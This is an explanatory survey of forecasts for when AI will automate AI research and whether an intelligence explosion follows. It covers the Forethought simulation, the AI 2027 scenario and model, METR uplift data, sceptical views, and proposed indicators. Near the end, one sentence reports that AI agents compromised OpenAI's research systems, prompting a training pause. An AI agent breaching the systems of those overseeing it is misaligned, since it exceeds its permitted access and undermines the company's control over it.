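Forecasters with access to the same evidence give dates decades apart. They differ on when AI will be able to do AI research without people, whether the returns to research (r) are above 1, how much a shortage of chips will slow progress, and how much work will be left for people. Some forecasts cover only what happens after full automation, while others are mostly about how long it will take to get there.

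### Three years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company, and doesn't predict when that will happen. They define full automation as the point when the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed, that labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

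The simulation runs a version of the growth equation many times, with different values for three main inputs:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software progress becomes at first | 2 to 32, median 8 | Small surveys of researchers, a simple economic model and judgement |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth in research effort and efficiency, adjusted by judgement |
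| Possible gain in software efficiency before it reaches its limit | 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold | A comparison with human learning, then largely guesswork |

In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress fit into less than one year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. In about 20%, more than ten years fit into one.

These results depend mainly on the first input, the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from using more chips, which the simulation doesn't allow. Software alone therefore has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one, and 20 times as fast to deliver ten. They treat each doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the initial speedup is above 6 in 60% of draws and above 20 in 17%. The simulation's unrounded results are close to these shares, with three years of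 progress in 57% of runs and ten in 18%. This suggests that over a single year, the gain from the feedback loop and the slowdown from the approaching limit roughly cancel out.

Feedback matters more for short bursts of progress. The initial speedup alone would give about a 21% chance of fitting three years of progress into four months, while the simulation, which includes feedback, gives 40%.

The evidence for the initial speedup is thin. Five researchers estimated how many times faster overall progress would be after full automation, and their answers averaged 5. When they estimated each source of the speedup separately, the average was 14. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They are more confident about the broad range. They think progress could easily be 3 times as fast for a year and might be 10 times as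 fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

### From automated coding to automated research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also describes the years before full automation, through a detailed story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose coding agents speed up its research. By mid-2027 the agents have made its progress 10 times as fast as it would be without AI (a "progress multiplier" of 10). The faster research then produces a superhuman AI researcher. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts AI past the human level around the middle of 2027 and at superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario was somewhat faster than its writers' median forecasts.

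Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, later replaced the story with a mathematical model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste, and then an intelligence explosion follows. The project uses these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code |
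| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate when the first milestone, the Automated Coder, will arrive. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the rest grows exponentially. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the coding uplift at 2 and thought that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. He guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

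The result is sensitive to both present-day values. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date becomes earlier, November 2027. If today's coding uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo takes as roughly a lower bound from METR's second trial, the date becomes later, spring 2030.

The full model adds growth in compute, the number of human researchers and the feedback from automation. The August version also includes the time it takes to train each new model, which slowed its explosions. Kokotajlo dated the Automated Coder in two other ways, from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and got similar answers, which made him slightly more confident. But he chose the uncertain values in all three calculations himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing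 views.

### How the dates have moved

The project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The December 2025 dates below come from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), and the April 2026 date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario: superintelligence by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Model: Automated Coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
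| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | All the authors: Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it seems, because it refers to a later milestone. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, saw only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

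Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the main reason for their update was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in their most aggressive forecasting model. By Greenblatt's rule, such a speedup would require a labour uplift of at least 2.6.

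They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
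| Keep only the full model's runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Nearly all five methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their data came from separate sources. The third row also forecasts when full autonomy will arrive using a record with no examples of it, since Anthropic rated none of its work as fully autonomous in August. The date in the last row is later if the runs must also match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because the model then has to fit a slower rise.

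The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. It gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Others shifted their forecasts in the same direction, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### The case for slower progress

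Larger expert panels have given much later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone close to the one the AI Futures Project thinks could arrive before 2028. Assuming it happens this century, the median AI expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel answered before METR's report came out, so some members may have changed their minds since.

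The long delay is plausible if skill at AI research doesn't carry over to other work. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027*, and that people were starting to realise how much inertia the real world has. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) repeats his comments. Even forecasters who expect fast progress allow for a long delay. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder wouldn't arrive before October 2070.

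AI could also automate research fairly soon without setting off an explosion. Forethought gives a 40% chance that progress slows after the initial speedup. Suppose that efficiency had been doubling every three months, as Forethought assumes, and full automation makes software progress 8 times as fast, but r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, as in the earlier example. The company would get about 17 doublings in the first year, worth just over two years of overall progress at the old rate. After three years, software progress would be back to its old pace, and the company would have made less than four years' worth of overall progress because it had no new chips.

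Some sceptics expect an even shorter burst. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. That gain would take ten months at the ordinary pace of software progress, one doubling every three months.

Naam instead looks at how well agents do real work at AI companies in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Forecasters have used capabilities indexes to extend METR's time horizons to newer models, assuming that each five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. Naam calculates that these estimates are 33 times too long for tasks at OpenAI and 41 times too long for tasks at Google, and that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long.

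A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would only delay the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would be 15 months behind if both doubled every three months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. That horizon was about 16 minutes in October. It will reach month-long tasks in August 2030 if it doubles every five months, the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's 50% horizon, or in early 2029 if it doubles every three months.

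Ryan Greenblatt estimates a smaller gap. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts 50% horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and estimates that the gap isn't growing quickly. OpenAI's data suggest that the gap is larger, since its 50% horizon in October was less than a fifth of what Claude Opus 4.6 had reached on METR's tasks in February. But the gap is much smaller at 50% success than at 80%. Greenblatt also found that horizons on tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times *longer* than on METR's. A company that can turn more of its research into such tasks could automate it sooner than Naam's figures imply.

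### Ahead of *AI 2027* and behind it

Lifland and colleagues say that an AI-driven factor of 1.7 is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, but the scenario's quantitative predictions have, on average, been running late. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that most qualitative predictions were on pace, while quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August they had raised that figure to 70–90%. These averages include benchmark scores, data centres and revenue, so the averages could be behind schedule even if AI's effect on research was ahead.

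Oddly, AI's effect on research had been the worst of these measures. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the forecasters' own early estimate put uplift at only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. If the same quantity was five months ahead by November, either it rose extremely fast or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. Some of both seems likely. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were actually 1.3 or 3 times the old one. With the same 80% share, AI's factor would then be 1.2 or 2.1, and at 1.2 the claim to be ahead of schedule would be hard to defend.

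Naam's figures don't rule out the higher estimates, because an agent can save time even on tasks it usually fails to finish alone. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, and an agent succeeds at such tasks 35% of the time. If instructing the agent and checking its result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the task takes 4.4 hours on average. The saving is larger if the researcher can correct the agent partway through. The 80% horizon shows how far agents are from working without people, while METR estimated how much faster people make progress with agents' help.

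The data also come from different companies. Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the public report. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the part due to AI is smaller than 1.7, and extrapolating from it gives later dates.

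The fast forecasts also assume that AI assistance will turn into full automation without a long delay. If the pace doubles while people still choose the problems, the maximum speedup could be only slightly more than twofold, because the work left to people limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. The doubling could also be a stage on the way to a much larger speedup.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

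Participants at the CSET workshop had this disagreement in July 2025, before most of the recent data existed. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, some people attributed this to limited general intelligence and others to the software that connects the model to the computer. Toner and colleagues explain that each side has a reason to expect the trend to return to what it predicted, so a new result rarely changes anyone's mind.

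The participants also disagreed about whether automating AI research would matter much outside AI companies. Some thought it self-evident that an AI able to do this research could learn most other work. Others expected it to need a lot of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in laboratories and factories. In that case, the effects elsewhere would come later than the explosion inside a company, giving governments time to respond.

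Despite this, they agreed that companies should collect more evidence. They grouped tests of AI research ability into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a whole research programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. TasteVal and TASTE have since tested parts of the third, with conflicting results. Good tests of the top level might not show much progress until shortly before full automation, so the workshop participants suggested watching how quickly AI improves at the lower ones.

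The other proposed indicators would come from inside companies:

- How much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, compared with those designed mainly by people. A rising share would show that managers trust AI's research taste.
- Whether companies lay off junior research engineers and hire more research scientists.
- How often people have to intervene, and how many advances would list an AI as first author.
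- Whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do.
- How long companies use their best models internally before releasing them.
- How much less compute it takes to reach a fixed training loss.

Tracking new kinds of work would be the most useful way to tell the scenarios apart, because success rates and spending on agents rise in all of them, at least for a while. If researchers at a company with very capable agents kept taking on new work that the agents couldn't do, that would support the workshop's fourth scenario, in which the work expands. If they ran out of such work, that would support either an explosion or a plateau caused by low returns, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss would help distinguish the two. Hiring is a weaker indicator, because a company might keep its researchers long after they had stopped contributing much.

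### Company goals and company predictions

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an internal goal that the company might completely fail to reach. In November 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards the goal. The earlier goal, an automated research intern by September 2026, was easier to reach because people still direct the intern, and OpenAI decided for itself whether it had succeeded.

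A goal is evidence of what a company is working on and how it may spend its money, but it isn't a probability estimate. OpenAI's description of the obstacles is more cautious than its target date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports the company's view that hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that compute could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

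Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it were more precise and thinks it unlikely to come true. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI, which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has, judging by METR's report. She works at METR but did not take part in the review.

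The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if AI companies go as fast as they technically can, which they don't always do. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after AI agents compromised its research systems. In August it restricted its Astra models, and the chips assigned to them fell by about 59% in a week. But the chips assigned to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the fall. A company can therefore slow down its most capable model while much of its other research continues.

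### The record of past forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd had been more bullish than most, but predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

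People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its effect on research. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

This record is a good reason to distrust panels that expect little to happen in the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because Todd mostly scored benchmarks, revenue and other measures that were already growing quickly. Progress also sped up during the period, so forecasts that extended the older trend were too low. Extending the trend in the same way would produce forecasts that are too high if progress slowed.

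Over longer periods, forecasters have predicted dates that were both too early and too late. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around that time, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s.
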